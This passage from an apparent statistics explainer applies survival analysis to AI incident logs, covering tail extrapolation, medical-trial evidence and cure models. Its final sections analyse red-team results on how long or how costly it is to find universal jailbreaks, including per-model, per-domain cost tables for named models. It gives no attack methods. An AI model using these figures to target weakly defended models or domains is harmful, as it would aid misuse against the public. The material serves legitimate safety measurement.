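At 82% censoring, the tail removed most of the bias at every sample size. The estimated coefficient was two to three times the true one without the tail, whereas the bias with it ranged from −44% in the smallest samples to +23% in the largest. The −5% bias at 500 people overstates how well the tail worked, because the bias was changing from negative to positive as the samples grew, and it then increased with sample size. Lotspeich and Garcia acknowledge the remaining bias and suggest that a fully parametric model might do better when censoring is this heavy.

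The estimates also varied widely. With 2,000 people and 82% censoring, the estimates made with a tail had a standard error of 0.27, when the true coefficient was 0.5. Complete data on about 36 people would have given the same precision.

At 49% censoring, the version without a tail had less bias in samples of 500 and 1,000. This was luck and does not justify leaving out the tail, because the bias fell from +25% to −6% as the samples grew and happened to cross zero at about 1,000. The coefficient on Z also supports including the tail. Without a tail, it was 47% to 50% too high at this level of censoring, whatever the sample size, while with a tail its bias was never more than about 7%.

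These are biases in a regression coefficient and don't translate directly into biases in a mean incident time. We can work out from the design that, with 82% censoring and 2,000 people, the longest observation would typically fall where the survival curve is still at about 0.39. A mean of X calculated only up to that point would be a little over 50% too low, whereas the coefficient was 117% too high. The coefficient probably rose because the filled-in times were too short and too close together, so the regression needed a steeper slope to explain the same differences in outcome.

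The design also explains why the bias without a tail shrank in larger samples. The simulated studies had no closing date, so the longest observation was typically later in a larger sample, and the curve fell further. It would typically stop at about 0.52 with 100 people and 0.39 with 2,000. The fleet's log has a closing date, so a larger fleet would not reduce the bias in this way.

The Weibull tail had an advantage in this test because the data came from a Weibull distribution. In the first of two checks on this, Lotspeich and Garcia used an exponential tail with the same Weibull data. That tail had the wrong shape but still gave less bias than dropping the curve to zero.

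In the second check, they drew X from a log-normal distribution and censored about 20%, 35% or 80% of the values. The bias in the coefficient was at most 4% with a tail and at most 16% without one, and the choice of extension made little difference. They had expected a larger bias without a tail, and attribute the result to the symmetry of the log-normal distribution. The log-normal distribution isn't symmetric, but the rest of their explanation is correct. The longest observed times in these simulations came late enough to cover most of the distribution, so there was little tail left to cut off.

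The heights of the curves confirm this. With 1,000 people and about 80% censoring, the log-normal curve would typically fall to about 0.05 before the data ran out, while the Weibull curve would stop at about 0.41. A tail that starts at 0.05 adds little error to the estimate even if its shape is wrong. The log-normal results therefore give little reason to trust a tail added to the fleet's curve, which would start at 0.889.

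Their real data are much closer to the fleet's situation. The Huntington's study followed 970 people at risk, and 238 were diagnosed during observation. The baseline survival curve was still at 0.89 when its data ended at 11.42 years. Lotspeich and Garcia attached a Weibull tail and used the results to choose 200 people for a hypothetical trial, looking for those whose symptoms would worsen fastest. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the versions with and without a tail disagreed on an average of 42 of the 200 places. One person ranked 43rd with the tail but 201st without it, just missing a place. The tail clearly affects who is chosen, but nobody knows the true diagnosis times, so the example can't show which list was better.

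They also limited the tail. Because human lifespans are finite, they assumed that a diagnosis would come within 60 years of the start of observation and counted the area under the curve only up to that point. An operator could set a similar limit if no deployment will run for more than, say, ten years. The exponential tail joined at month 12 would then give an average of 71 incident-free months out of 120, instead of a full mean of 102. This is a restricted mean with a ten-year horizon, and 84% of it still comes from the tail.

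## Checking whether the tail can be trusted

Most of the tails fitted so far gave the fleet a full mean between 50 and 141 months, with about nine-tenths of that mean coming from the tail. No test that uses only the log can identify the right tail.

### Why every tail fits the log equally well

The *likelihood* of a survival curve is the probability of the logged data if that curve is true. Each system contributes one factor to it. A system with an incident at month 3 contributes the size of the curve's drop at that month, and a system censored at month 8 contributes S(8), the probability of lasting longer than eight months. Nobody observed any system after month 12, so none of the factors involves the curve after that date. Two curves that agree up to month 12 therefore have the same likelihood, even if they differ later.

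The two curves can still have different means. The area under each curve is 11.4 months up to month 12, but the area after that can be anything from zero, if the curve drops at once, to infinity, if it levels off above zero. So for any mean of 11.4 months or more, some curve has that mean and fits the log equally well. Statisticians say the mean is *not identifiable* from such data, however large the fleet is.

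Here are four possible tails for the Kaplan-Meier curve after month 12, all passing through S(12) = 0.8892. The Weibull tails have the form S(t) = 0.8892^((t/12)^shape), and the log-logistic tail is S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.0104t). They are not fitted to the early months.

| Continuation | Hazard | S at 2 years | S at 5 years | Full mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 1.5 | Rises | 0.717 | 0.269 | 45 months |
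| Weibull, shape 1 (exponential) | Constant | 0.791 | 0.556 | 102 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | Falls | 0.826 | 0.696 | 324 months |
| Log-logistic, shape 1 | Falls | 0.801 | 0.616 | Infinite |

The log-logistic tail stays below the Weibull tail of shape 0.7 for more than 60 years, yet its mean is infinite, while the Weibull mean is 324 months. All of the difference comes from times that no operator will ever observe.

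An infinite mean may look like a mathematical curiosity, but it can arise in an ordinary way. Suppose each system has its own constant hazard, and these hazards vary across the fleet according to an exponential distribution with an average of about 1% a month. The fleet's survival curve is then exactly this log-logistic curve. Every system fails eventually, but a few have hazards so close to zero that the average time is infinite. (The time to find a jailbreak can have an infinite mean for the same reason, if some prompts are much harder to break than others.)

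A second year of data could rule out a mean of 45 months (shape 1.5), but it could not separate a mean of 102 months (constant hazard) from an infinite one (log-logistic tail). If the operator kept watching the 418 systems that reached month 12, the expected number of incidents in the second year would be 81 with shape 1.5, 46 with a constant hazard and 30 with shape 0.7. Those three numbers are far enough apart to tell which shape fits best. The log-logistic tail predicts 42, however, and nobody could distinguish 42 from 46 in a fleet of this size.

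### Complete data have a similar limit

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no finite sample gives a useful upper confidence limit for a distribution's mean unless we assume something about the distribution. This holds even without censoring. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) has a short proof that needs only two possible values and carries over to incident times.

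Suppose an operator watches 1,000 systems until all have failed, every one at month 12, and calculates a 95% upper limit of, say, 13 months for the mean. If one in 10,000 systems of this kind lasts a million months and the rest fail at month 12, the true mean is about 112 months. A sample of 1,000 still has a 90% chance of including none of the long-lived systems, and the operator would then report the same 13 months. The limit is therefore wrong at least 90% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time. A limit of 1,000 months would fail in the same way if the rare systems lasted long enough.

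The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for quantities that can be arbitrarily large in both directions. Incident times cannot be negative, and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) points out that this restriction alone makes some inference about a mean possible. But it helps only in setting a lower limit on the mean. A few long incident times are enough to show that the mean isn't small, because no negative times can offset them.

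A known maximum deployment length sets an upper limit. If no deployment can run for more than ten years, the fleet's average incident-free time within those ten years must lie between 11.4 months and 11.4 + 0.889 × 108 = 107.4 months, apart from chance error. This range is still very wide, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the shape of the tail.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have tested extrapolation far more than anyone in AI, because health agencies have to estimate lifetime benefits from short trials. In 2017 cancer appraisals for England's agency, NICE, the models projected 31.4 years ahead on average, about 15 times the median follow-up. *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* (Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard, 2020) cites that figure from a review, then uses simulation to test how well such models work.

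Gallacher and colleagues started from one treatment group in each of four trials. In two of the groups, events were about as rare as in the fleet. In APHINITY, 171 of 2,400 breast cancer patients had an event, and in MURANO, 15 of 194 leukaemia patients had died. They fitted three formulas to each group (exponential, Weibull and generalised gamma, which is more flexible and has three parameters) and treated each fitted curve as the truth, which gave 12 scenarios. For each scenario they simulated 10,000 data sets, censored them as in the trial, fitted eight formulas and compared the estimated restricted means with the true one. The horizon for APHINITY was 52 years, but the data covered only about four.

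This table gives the share of APHINITY estimates that came within 10% of the truth. In the last two rows, an analyst fits all the formulas and keeps the one with the best score on AIC or BIC, two standard measures of fit.

| Formula fitted | Truth: exponential | Truth: Weibull | Truth: generalised gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 99% | 28% | 16% |
| Weibull | 71% | 60% | 59% |
| Gamma | 77% | 68% | 65% |
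| Log-logistic | 56% | 35% | 29% |
| Generalised gamma | 29% | 20% | 20% |
| Gompertz | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Generalised F | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Log-normal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best AIC | 67% | 23% | 18% |
| Best BIC | 93% | 25% | 15% |

When the hazard was constant, the exponential formula did extremely well, even though only 7% of patients had an event. This is the strongest argument for the fleet's 102-month estimate. But to rely on the formula, the analyst has to know that the hazard will stay constant. The formula usually missed the true value when the hazard changed over time.

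Knowing the right formula didn't always guarantee an accurate estimate either. When the truth was a generalised gamma curve with a restricted mean of 333 months, the generalised gamma estimates were only 1% too high on average, but the middle 90% of them ran from 186 to 478 months. An operator has one log and gets one estimate, which can be far off even when the average bias is small. The errors in a full mean would probably be larger, since the restricted mean cuts off the longest tails at 52 years.

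A third trial, of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, had many more events (437 among 542 patients), and its hazard fell sharply after two months. Even with more events, formulas that could not match the shape of the hazard gave large errors. When the true distribution was a generalised gamma, the exponential and Weibull estimates were 56% to 57% too low on average, while the Gompertz estimate was 152% too high.

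In *Bias and precision of measures of survival gain from right-censored data* (2015), Lamb, Williamson and colleagues simulated trials with constant, rising and falling Weibull hazards and compared three ways to measure how much a treatment prolongs survival. The estimated differences in median, restricted mean and extended mean survival all tended to be too small, but the difference in extended mean was the least biased. This supports using some tail rather than none when the target is the full mean, though it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

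Real trials with later follow-up allow a more direct test. Monnickendam's *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit* fitted 13 models to early results from immunotherapy drug trials and compared the predictions with what happened later. The predicted restricted mean was too low in 184 of 271 extrapolations. Longer follow-up raised the estimate of the full mean in 196 of 270 cases, and by more than 20% in 122 of them. The extrapolations aren't independent, because many models used the same trials, but the predictions were clearly too low more often than too high. This is probably because some patients on these drugs survive for a very long time, so the hazard fell after the early data ended.

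The log-normal and log-logistic models changed least when Monnickendam added the later data, but the log-normal was the worst of the eight models in the APHINITY simulations. So a model's performance in one disease is a poor guide to its performance in another, let alone for AI systems.

In *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data*, Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023) studied 1,853 Dutch patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They cut the records off at 3, 6, 8, 10 and 13 years where possible and extrapolated survival from each cut. In one trial group, the three-year cut contained 25 deaths, and 77% of patients were censored. Estimates of mean lifetime survival from that cut ranged from 5 to 22.5 years, depending on the model. The patients' average age was 74, so the highest estimate implies that they would live to about 96 on average, which a doctor could reject at once.

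The errors became small in every group once eight or more years of data were available, partly because fewer years were left to predict. When Bakker and colleagues measured the error only over the extrapolated years, it shrank much less as data were added.

A narrow margin of error doesn't show that a tail is right. Kearns, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?*, fitted seven formulas to four artificial data sets, each with 400 people and one year of follow-up. For the data set with a constant hazard, the standard error of the mean was 0.05 years with the exponential formula and 0.36 years with the Gompertz. With the log-logistic formula, the standard error of the hazard fell from 0.13 at one year to 0.04 at four because the formula forces the hazard itself towards zero. Data that stop at one year give no reason to be more certain about year four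 than about year one.

### Scores for goodness of fit

Analysts usually compare formulas with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2K − 2 log L,

BIC = K log n − 2 log L,

where L is the likelihood, K is the number of parameters estimated and n is the number of systems. Lower scores are better. Both reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, and the penalty in BIC is heavier for all but tiny samples.

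Neither score contains information about the period after the log ends. If an operator keeps the Kaplan-Meier curve up to month 12 and attaches different tails, the likelihoods are identical and only the penalties differ. The tail with the fewest parameters therefore always scores best, regardless of when later incidents occur.

If the operator fits each formula to the whole curve instead, the scores compare how well the formulas describe the first year. For the fleet, the exponential formula gives a mean of 107 months. A Weibull formula gives a mean of about 47 months and a shape of 1.43, which means the hazard rises over time. The Weibull's AIC is better by about 9 points and its BIC by about 4, which most analysts would consider good support.

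That support comes from the recorded dates. Suppose the 40 incidents at month 3 had been spread evenly over the first three months, the 19 at month 6 over the next three, and the 22 at month 10 over the next four. The Weibull shape would then be 0.80, which means a falling hazard, and the mean would be about 220 months. The Weibull would still have the better AIC, now by about 3 points, but the exponential would have the better BIC. An operator who relied on AIC would report a mean of 47 months from the original log and about 220 from the evenly spread one, although both logs have the same number of incidents in each period.

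AIC and BIC were also unreliable in the simulations. When the APHINITY data were simulated from a Weibull distribution, the Weibull formula had the best AIC in only 7% of data sets and the best BIC in 1%. Gallacher and colleagues found that BIC was generally the better guide when follow-up was mature, but they warn against relying on either score alone.

*Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more flexible models would extrapolate better. The simulated patients had a hazard that changed direction at about 6 and 21 months and kept rising after that, and were followed for two, three or four years. The flexible models described the observed period better than the standard formulas did, but with two years of data none of them detected the long-term rise. Despite their poor fit, the standard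 formulas often gave some of the better extrapolations from short or medium follow-up, but only because their falling hazards happened to pass close to the true rising one.

### Holding back the latest months

An operator can also fit the tail to the early part of the log and check how well it predicts the rest. The fleet's curve is at 0.936 at month 6. The four shapes, each fitted to pass through that point, give the following predictions for month 12.

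| Shape | Predicted S(12) |
|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 1.5 | 0.829 |
| Weibull, shape 1 | 0.876 |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 0.898 |
| Log-logistic, shape 1 | 0.880 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.889, with a 95% interval from 0.865 to 0.914. Only the fit with shape 1.5 differs from this estimate by more than chance can easily explain, and 1.5 is close to the shape with the best AIC and BIC. If the systems share flaws, as in the example of the 20 model versions, even this difference could be due to chance.

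This check is worth doing because it tests prediction, which is what we use the tail for. But it covers only six months, and the three tail shapes that pass it have means of 102 months, 324 months and infinity.

A tail can also pass a check and fail soon afterwards. Kearns and colleagues' 2021 paper includes a trial of 1,183 men with prostate cancer. In the early data, with a median follow-up of 12.8 months and 552 deaths, the hazard was rising, and most of the models they chose continued the rise. In the placebo group, the hazard began to fall almost as soon as the early data ended. In the treated group, it kept rising, but more slowly, until about two and a half years, and then fell. None of the models predicted the turn. Holding back a few months of the early data to test the models would probably have made the rising hazard look more believable, because the hazard really was rising in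 those months.

The 2019 paper by Kearns and colleagues mentions a Weibull model fitted to eight years of registry data. The model predicted those eight years accurately for one treatment, but was badly wrong when researchers compared it with 16 years of data.

### Systems that may never fail

So far the tails have mostly assumed that every system fails eventually. An operator may suspect that some never will, perhaps because they only answer questions from a fixed list. The usual model splits the fleet in two:

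S(t) = p + (1 − p) × Sᵤ(t),

where p is the never-failing fraction and Sᵤ(t) is the survival function of the systems that can fail. As time passes, Sᵤ(t) goes to zero and the fleet's curve levels off at p.

If p, the share of systems that will never have an incident, is above zero, the mean time across all systems is infinite. The operator then has to report p and the mean among systems that can fail instead. Tai, Wang and Wells (2024), in *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors*, recommend a similar separation for cancer trials, where a treatment may cure some patients and only delay the disease in others.

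The fleet's log is consistent with any p from 0 to 0.889. If p is 0.889, all the incidents that will ever happen have already happened, and the mean among systems that can fail, using Efron's weights, is 732/110.8 = 6.6 months. If p is 0, every system can fail, and the mean again depends on which of the earlier tails we choose.

Short follow-up tends to make the estimated never-failing fraction too large, because systems that haven't failed yet look just like systems that never will. In *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, Latimer and Adler (2022) describe a NICE appraisal of a leukaemia treatment in which the estimated cure fraction differed by 35 percentage points between models. The manufacturer's preferred model had more patients cured than had remained event-free in the trials, and the committee chose a model with a lower fraction. An operator can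 apply the same check, since p cannot exceed the final height of the observed curve except by chance. Monnickendam found cure models unreliable on immature data and advised against using them there.

Several tests check whether follow-up was long enough to estimate p. Follow-up is *sufficient* if observation can last at least as long as the longest possible time to an incident among systems that can fail. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) explains a test that Maller and Zhou proposed in the 1990s. The test measures the gap between the last incident and the last observation, then counts the incidents in a period of the same length just before the gap. A long gap after many incidents suggests that no more incidents will occur.

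For the fleet, the gap runs from month 10 to month 12, and 22 of the 1,000 systems had incidents in the two months before it (after month 8, up to and including month 10). The test's p-value is

(1 − 22/1,000)^1,000 = 0.0000000002.

It would be absurd to take this result at face value, as overwhelming evidence that follow-up was sufficient and that 88.9% of the fleet will never have an incident. The fleet also had no incidents before month 3, when the gap was longer and more systems were under observation, and then 40 systems failed on one date. Two months without incidents mean very little when incidents come in batches, as they do in this log, and shared flaws make batches likely for AI systems.

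The test has faults even with better data. Maller and Zhou noted that it can wrongly find follow-up sufficient more often than its nominal error rate. Yuen and Musta argue that strict sufficiency is unrealistic, since a late event is rarely impossible. Their test accepts follow-up as practically sufficient if, say, at most 1% of the systems that can fail would do so after observation ends. It assumes that incidents among these systems don't become more frequent late in the curve. It also requires the analyst to choose a time after which an incident is practically impossible, and nobody knows that time for AI systems.

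Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, assume the opposite, that follow-up is sufficient, and look for evidence against it. In one set of simulations with 400 people and a 30% cure fraction, their test detected insufficient follow-up between 13% and 65% of the time. With 1,800 people, it did so at least 94% of the time. A small fleet could therefore easily pass the test despite insufficient follow-up, because it has too little data to reveal the problem. Yuen and Musta consider it safer to assume that follow-up is insufficient when in doubt, because wrongly assuming that it is sufficient does more damage.

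When an operator has several model versions, follow-up may be long enough for one version and too short for another. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) extend the practical test to such groups in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*. They found that requiring every group to pass separately was too strict and often failed to detect sufficient follow-up.

The newest approach, in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026), also estimates how much more follow-up is needed. It fits a Weibull model in which a fraction p of systems never fails, then compares p with the last height of the Kaplan-Meier curve. If the curve is still well above p, follow-up was too short. The fitted model then gives the time at which only a chosen small share of the systems that can fail would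 not yet have failed. If every system in the fleet can fail and the hazard stays at 0.98% a month, that share would fall to 1% after 102 × log(100) = 470 months, or 39 years. This calculation is useful for showing an insurer how short a one-year log is, but it is circular as a check on the tail because it assumes that the fitted formula holds after the data end.

### Extreme-value methods

Some statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate the never-failing fraction when follow-up is too short. The correction in Xie and colleagues' test uses three equally spaced times, the last at the end of the data. It compares the share of systems that failed between the first and second times with the share that failed between the second and third. If the second share is smaller, the correction assumes that later shares keep shrinking by the same ratio and adds them all up.

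The estimated share of systems that never fail depends heavily on which three months are used. At months 2, 7 and 12, the share of the fleet that has failed is 0, 6.4% and 11.1%. The second increase is 73% of the first. If this ratio continues, the total share that fails is 6.4% / (1 − 0.73), or about 24%, so 76% never fail. With months 8, 10 and 12, there is no increase in the second interval, and the estimate is that 89% never fail. With months 4, 8 and 12, the second increase is larger than the first, and the formula gives a total of 1.5%, which is less than the share that has already failed. Xie and colleagues' rules allow all three sets of months. The method works only if the curve is smooth and already flattening, and the fleet's curve isn't.

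*Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2019) uses a version for tails that fall slowly, like a power of time. It shows that with a fixed length of follow-up, the estimates converge, as the sample grows, to approximations of the true values that become accurate only as follow-up lengthens. If the tail falls slowly enough, the mean is infinite even among systems that will all fail. Extreme-value methods can reduce the bias in p, as Tai and colleagues also note, but they replace one assumption about the tail with another.

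### Outside data and expert judgement

We can't determine the shape of the tail from the log, so we need evidence from elsewhere. *Extrapolation of Survival Curves from Cancer Trials Using External Information* (Guyot, Ades and colleagues, 2016) shows how much an estimated mean can depend on the tail. It re-analysed a five-year trial of the drug cetuximab, given with radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Three models fitted the data similarly well, but two log-normal models put the average gain in life expectancy at 80.4 and 32.3 months, and a generalised gamma model put it at 13.9.

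Guyot and colleagues then added three kinds of outside information. Population statistics limited how long patients could survive in the model, a cancer registry provided survival rates from the sixth year onwards, and knowledge of how the drug works suggested that its benefit would end by about year six. A flexible model that used all three gave a gain of 4.7 months, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.1.

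Adding the population statistics alone did not bring the estimates near 4.7 months. The gain moved from 32.3 to 32.4 months in one log-normal model and from 50.9 to 31.7 months in a second generalised gamma model, and both models then fitted the trial worse. The estimate depended heavily on which outside information the researchers used and whether their model was flexible enough to accommodate it. Nobody knows the patients' true gain, so the example can't prove that 4.7 months was right, but readers can challenge the reasons for that estimate in a way they can't challenge the choice of a log-normal formula.

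AI has no equivalent of a cancer registry, and the closest thing would be an operator's own older deployments, followed well past month 12 and added to the table with delayed entry. They would show whether the hazard tends to rise or fall in the second and third years, although they would probably run on older models. Histories of security flaws in ordinary software could suggest how often new flaws appear in a product after years of use, which seems most relevant to agents that run code or connect to other tools. Attacks by testers could show how many attempts a system withstands, but the operator would also have to estimate how often real attackers will try. Contract lengths and retirement dates can set a maximum running time.

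Experts can help to choose between tails. Few people have a useful opinion about a Weibull shape parameter, but an engineer might be able to estimate how many of 100 systems with no incident in their first year will have one in their second. The four tails at the start of this section imply about 19, 11, 7 and 10 systems. An answer near 20 would support a rising hazard, and the engineer should be able to give a reason for it, such as plans to grant the systems more permissions. An answer near 10 would not help to distinguish a mean of 102 months from an infinite one.

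### Hazards that change after the log ends

Outside data from the past can also mislead, because later events can change an AI system's hazard. A supplier may patch a flaw or replace the model. Customers may give the system new tasks, or connect it to payments and email. An attacker may publish a method that works on every deployment of the same model.

Take the exponential tail with its mean of 102 months, and suppose for simplicity that all systems launched together. If an attack published at month 24 permanently doubles the hazard, the mean becomes

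11.4 + 10.1 + 0.791 × 51.1 = 62 months,

where 10.1 is the area between months 12 and 24, and 51.1 is the average further time at the doubled hazard. If a patch at month 24 halves the hazard instead, the mean is 183 months. The first-year log is the same in both cases, and so is everything observed in the second year.

More flexible formulas don't avoid this problem. Latimer and Adler point out that spline models produce no new turning points in the hazard after the observed period unless the analyst adds outside information. An operator can check how much past patches and attacks changed the hazard, and use those changes to try out different futures. This gives a range of means, and its width depends on which futures the operator chooses to include.

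In medicine, the disease usually stays much the same while researchers wait for longer follow-up. But an AI deployment that lasts eight years will probably run on several models, including some that nobody has trained yet, and its first-year incident rate is weak evidence about the later ones.

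## Estimating the time until a jailbreak is found

Discovering a jailbreak can raise the hazard of every deployment of a model on the same day. A *jailbreak* is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. Testers have begun to publish how much effort they need to find one. Some of these figures are right-censored, like the fleet's incident times, but the figures differ from ordinary incident times in several ways.

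### Effort, spread and patches

The time until a jailbreak is found is measured in the searcher's effort, in hours, queries or dollars. Suppose a model takes an average of 100 hours of skilled search to break. If attackers together search for 20 hours a week, the first jailbreak takes about five weeks to find. If they search for 200 hours a week, it takes about half a week, though the model is equally robust. To give an insurer an estimate in months, the operator would therefore also need to know how many hours a week attackers search, which attackers don't publish.

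A universal jailbreak is also an extreme case of a shared flaw. If the fleet's 1,000 deployments all run the same model with the same safeguards, the correlation ρ between them is close to 1, and they count as about one deployment. For jailbreaks, each row in the table should therefore represent one version of the model together with its safeguards.

After someone finds a jailbreak, the developer usually changes the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again. The patched version gets a new row, with the effort set back to zero. The time until the next jailbreak may differ from the first, though. A searcher who has already broken the model can try variations on the old method, which shortens the search, but the patch may have closed the easiest way in, which lengthens it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier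 AI Trends Report* (2025) explains that developers can't patch models whose weights anyone can download, because they no longer host them. Those models therefore don't get a new row.

### Hours of expert search

The institute is a government body that tests AI models, often with the companies that make them. Its report gives four comparisons of how long its experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak.

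| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows the best-known result, in which finding a jailbreak took about 40 times as long for a model released six months after the other. But the two searches were quite different. The experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes hardly measures a search, while the later model required a new attack. Once found, the two jailbreaks succeeded on 98% and 89% of requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team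 (the group that plays the attacker), calls the time to attack "a pretty rough metric".

One discovery time per model gives only a rough estimate of the mean. If the search has a constant hazard, discovery times follow an exponential distribution, and a single time t gives a 95% interval for the mean from t/3.7 to 39.5t. A time of seven hours is therefore consistent with a mean between 1.9 and 277 hours, and a time of ten minutes with a mean between 3 minutes and 6.6 hours.

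The comparison between two models is a little more informative. If both were equally hard to break, the chance that the second search would take at least r times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + r). For a ratio of 42 (seven hours against ten minutes), that is 2.3%, so the later model probably was harder. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two means runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The tenfold gap between providers could arise by chance in one comparison out of eleven. If expert search times vary less than an exponential distribution implies, all these intervals are too wide, but one time per model is not enough to judge the variation. Testing the same model with ten experts who each started fresh would narrow the interval for the mean to between 0.6 and 2.1 times their average time.

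The time it takes to jailbreak one model is also a poor guide to the time for the next. The institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation (R² of 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into defences, and no one can predict that from a log of past models.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. This time is not directly comparable with the earlier seven-hour search, which was for biological misuse. The institute has found that jailbreaking the same model can take 10 minutes in one domain and five hours in another.

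The next model, GPT-5.6, came out in July. According to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Several rounds on one model are more useful than one because they can show whether successive patches make jailbreaks take longer to find, but only if the testers publish the hours spent on each round.

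OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 included automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which used computing equal to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip. This figure measures exposure. To turn it into a discovery rate, we would also need the number of distinct jailbreaks the searches found.

For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a refusal rate instead of a time. Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, so about a fifth as many get through. That doesn't mean a jailbreak takes five times as long to find, because the tests use a prepared set of attacks, and a real attacker would move on to others.

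### The cost table

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures search effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four developers in June and July 2026. They randomly assembled 1,000 candidate attacks from 67 building blocks and tried them on harmful requests in five domains. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

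This is their estimate of what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

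The eight exact figures come from a product:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The imagined attacker tries candidates in random order on eight requests each and drops any that succeed on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. The last factor raises the estimate if the working candidates are mostly variations on one idea, because it is harder to find one particular idea than any one of several.

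Other definitions of the cost give very different figures. Dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro across all domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok in hacking, where the table has $206. That would make hacking Grok's weakest domain, whereas in the table its weakest is chemistry. An attacker who skips the quick screen and runs the full test on every candidate would pay 5 to 11 times the figures in the table. In every case, Grok is the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and no jailbreak was found in the other two models.

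### What "above $14,200" means

In 12 of the 20 cells, no candidate qualified as a universal jailbreak. The expected number of candidates an attacker must try is 1 divided by the share that work, so a share of zero would make the cost infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore use a cautious upper limit for the share. If none of n randomly chosen candidates works, we can be 95% confident that the true share is no more than about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 1,000 candidates, that limit is about 0.3%, or one in 334, and trying 334 candidates costs $14,200.

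The bound depends as much on the number of candidates tried as on how hard the model is to break. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 candidates without success, the same calculation would have given about $142,000. All 12 cells have the same figure, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The table is therefore not evidence that Claude Fable 5 is harder to break in biology than Grok 4.5, or that the two are equally hard.

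Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount, with 95% confidence. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that attackers will spend at least this much on average. If exactly 0.3% of candidates work, about one attacker in ten will find a jailbreak after spending $1,420 or less, and 63% will find one after spending $14,200 or less.

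The estimate assumes that a jailbreak exists because zero successes are also consistent with a share of exactly zero. In that case, the mean cost would be infinite, just as the mean time to an incident is infinite for a fleet in which some systems never fail. The $14,200 is a lower limit with no matching upper limit.

"Exists" also has a narrow meaning in this calculation. The kit can produce more than 100 million different candidates, so a share of 0.3% would still leave about 300,000 that work. The kit leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A jailbreak of that kind could cost more or less than $14,200, and the table doesn't include an estimate for it.

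Tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that the search method matters. The UK institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round before the launch, but FAR.AI's search found none in GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after it. OpenAI had patched the reported attacks in between, which may fully explain the difference. But the institute's experts could also invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's search could only recombine existing ones.

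The two shortcuts that failed for the fleet don't give a valid average cost for the table either. Averaging only the eight exact costs gives $276. Counting each bound as an exact cost gives $8,630, which is at best a restricted mean over the first $14,200 of spending.

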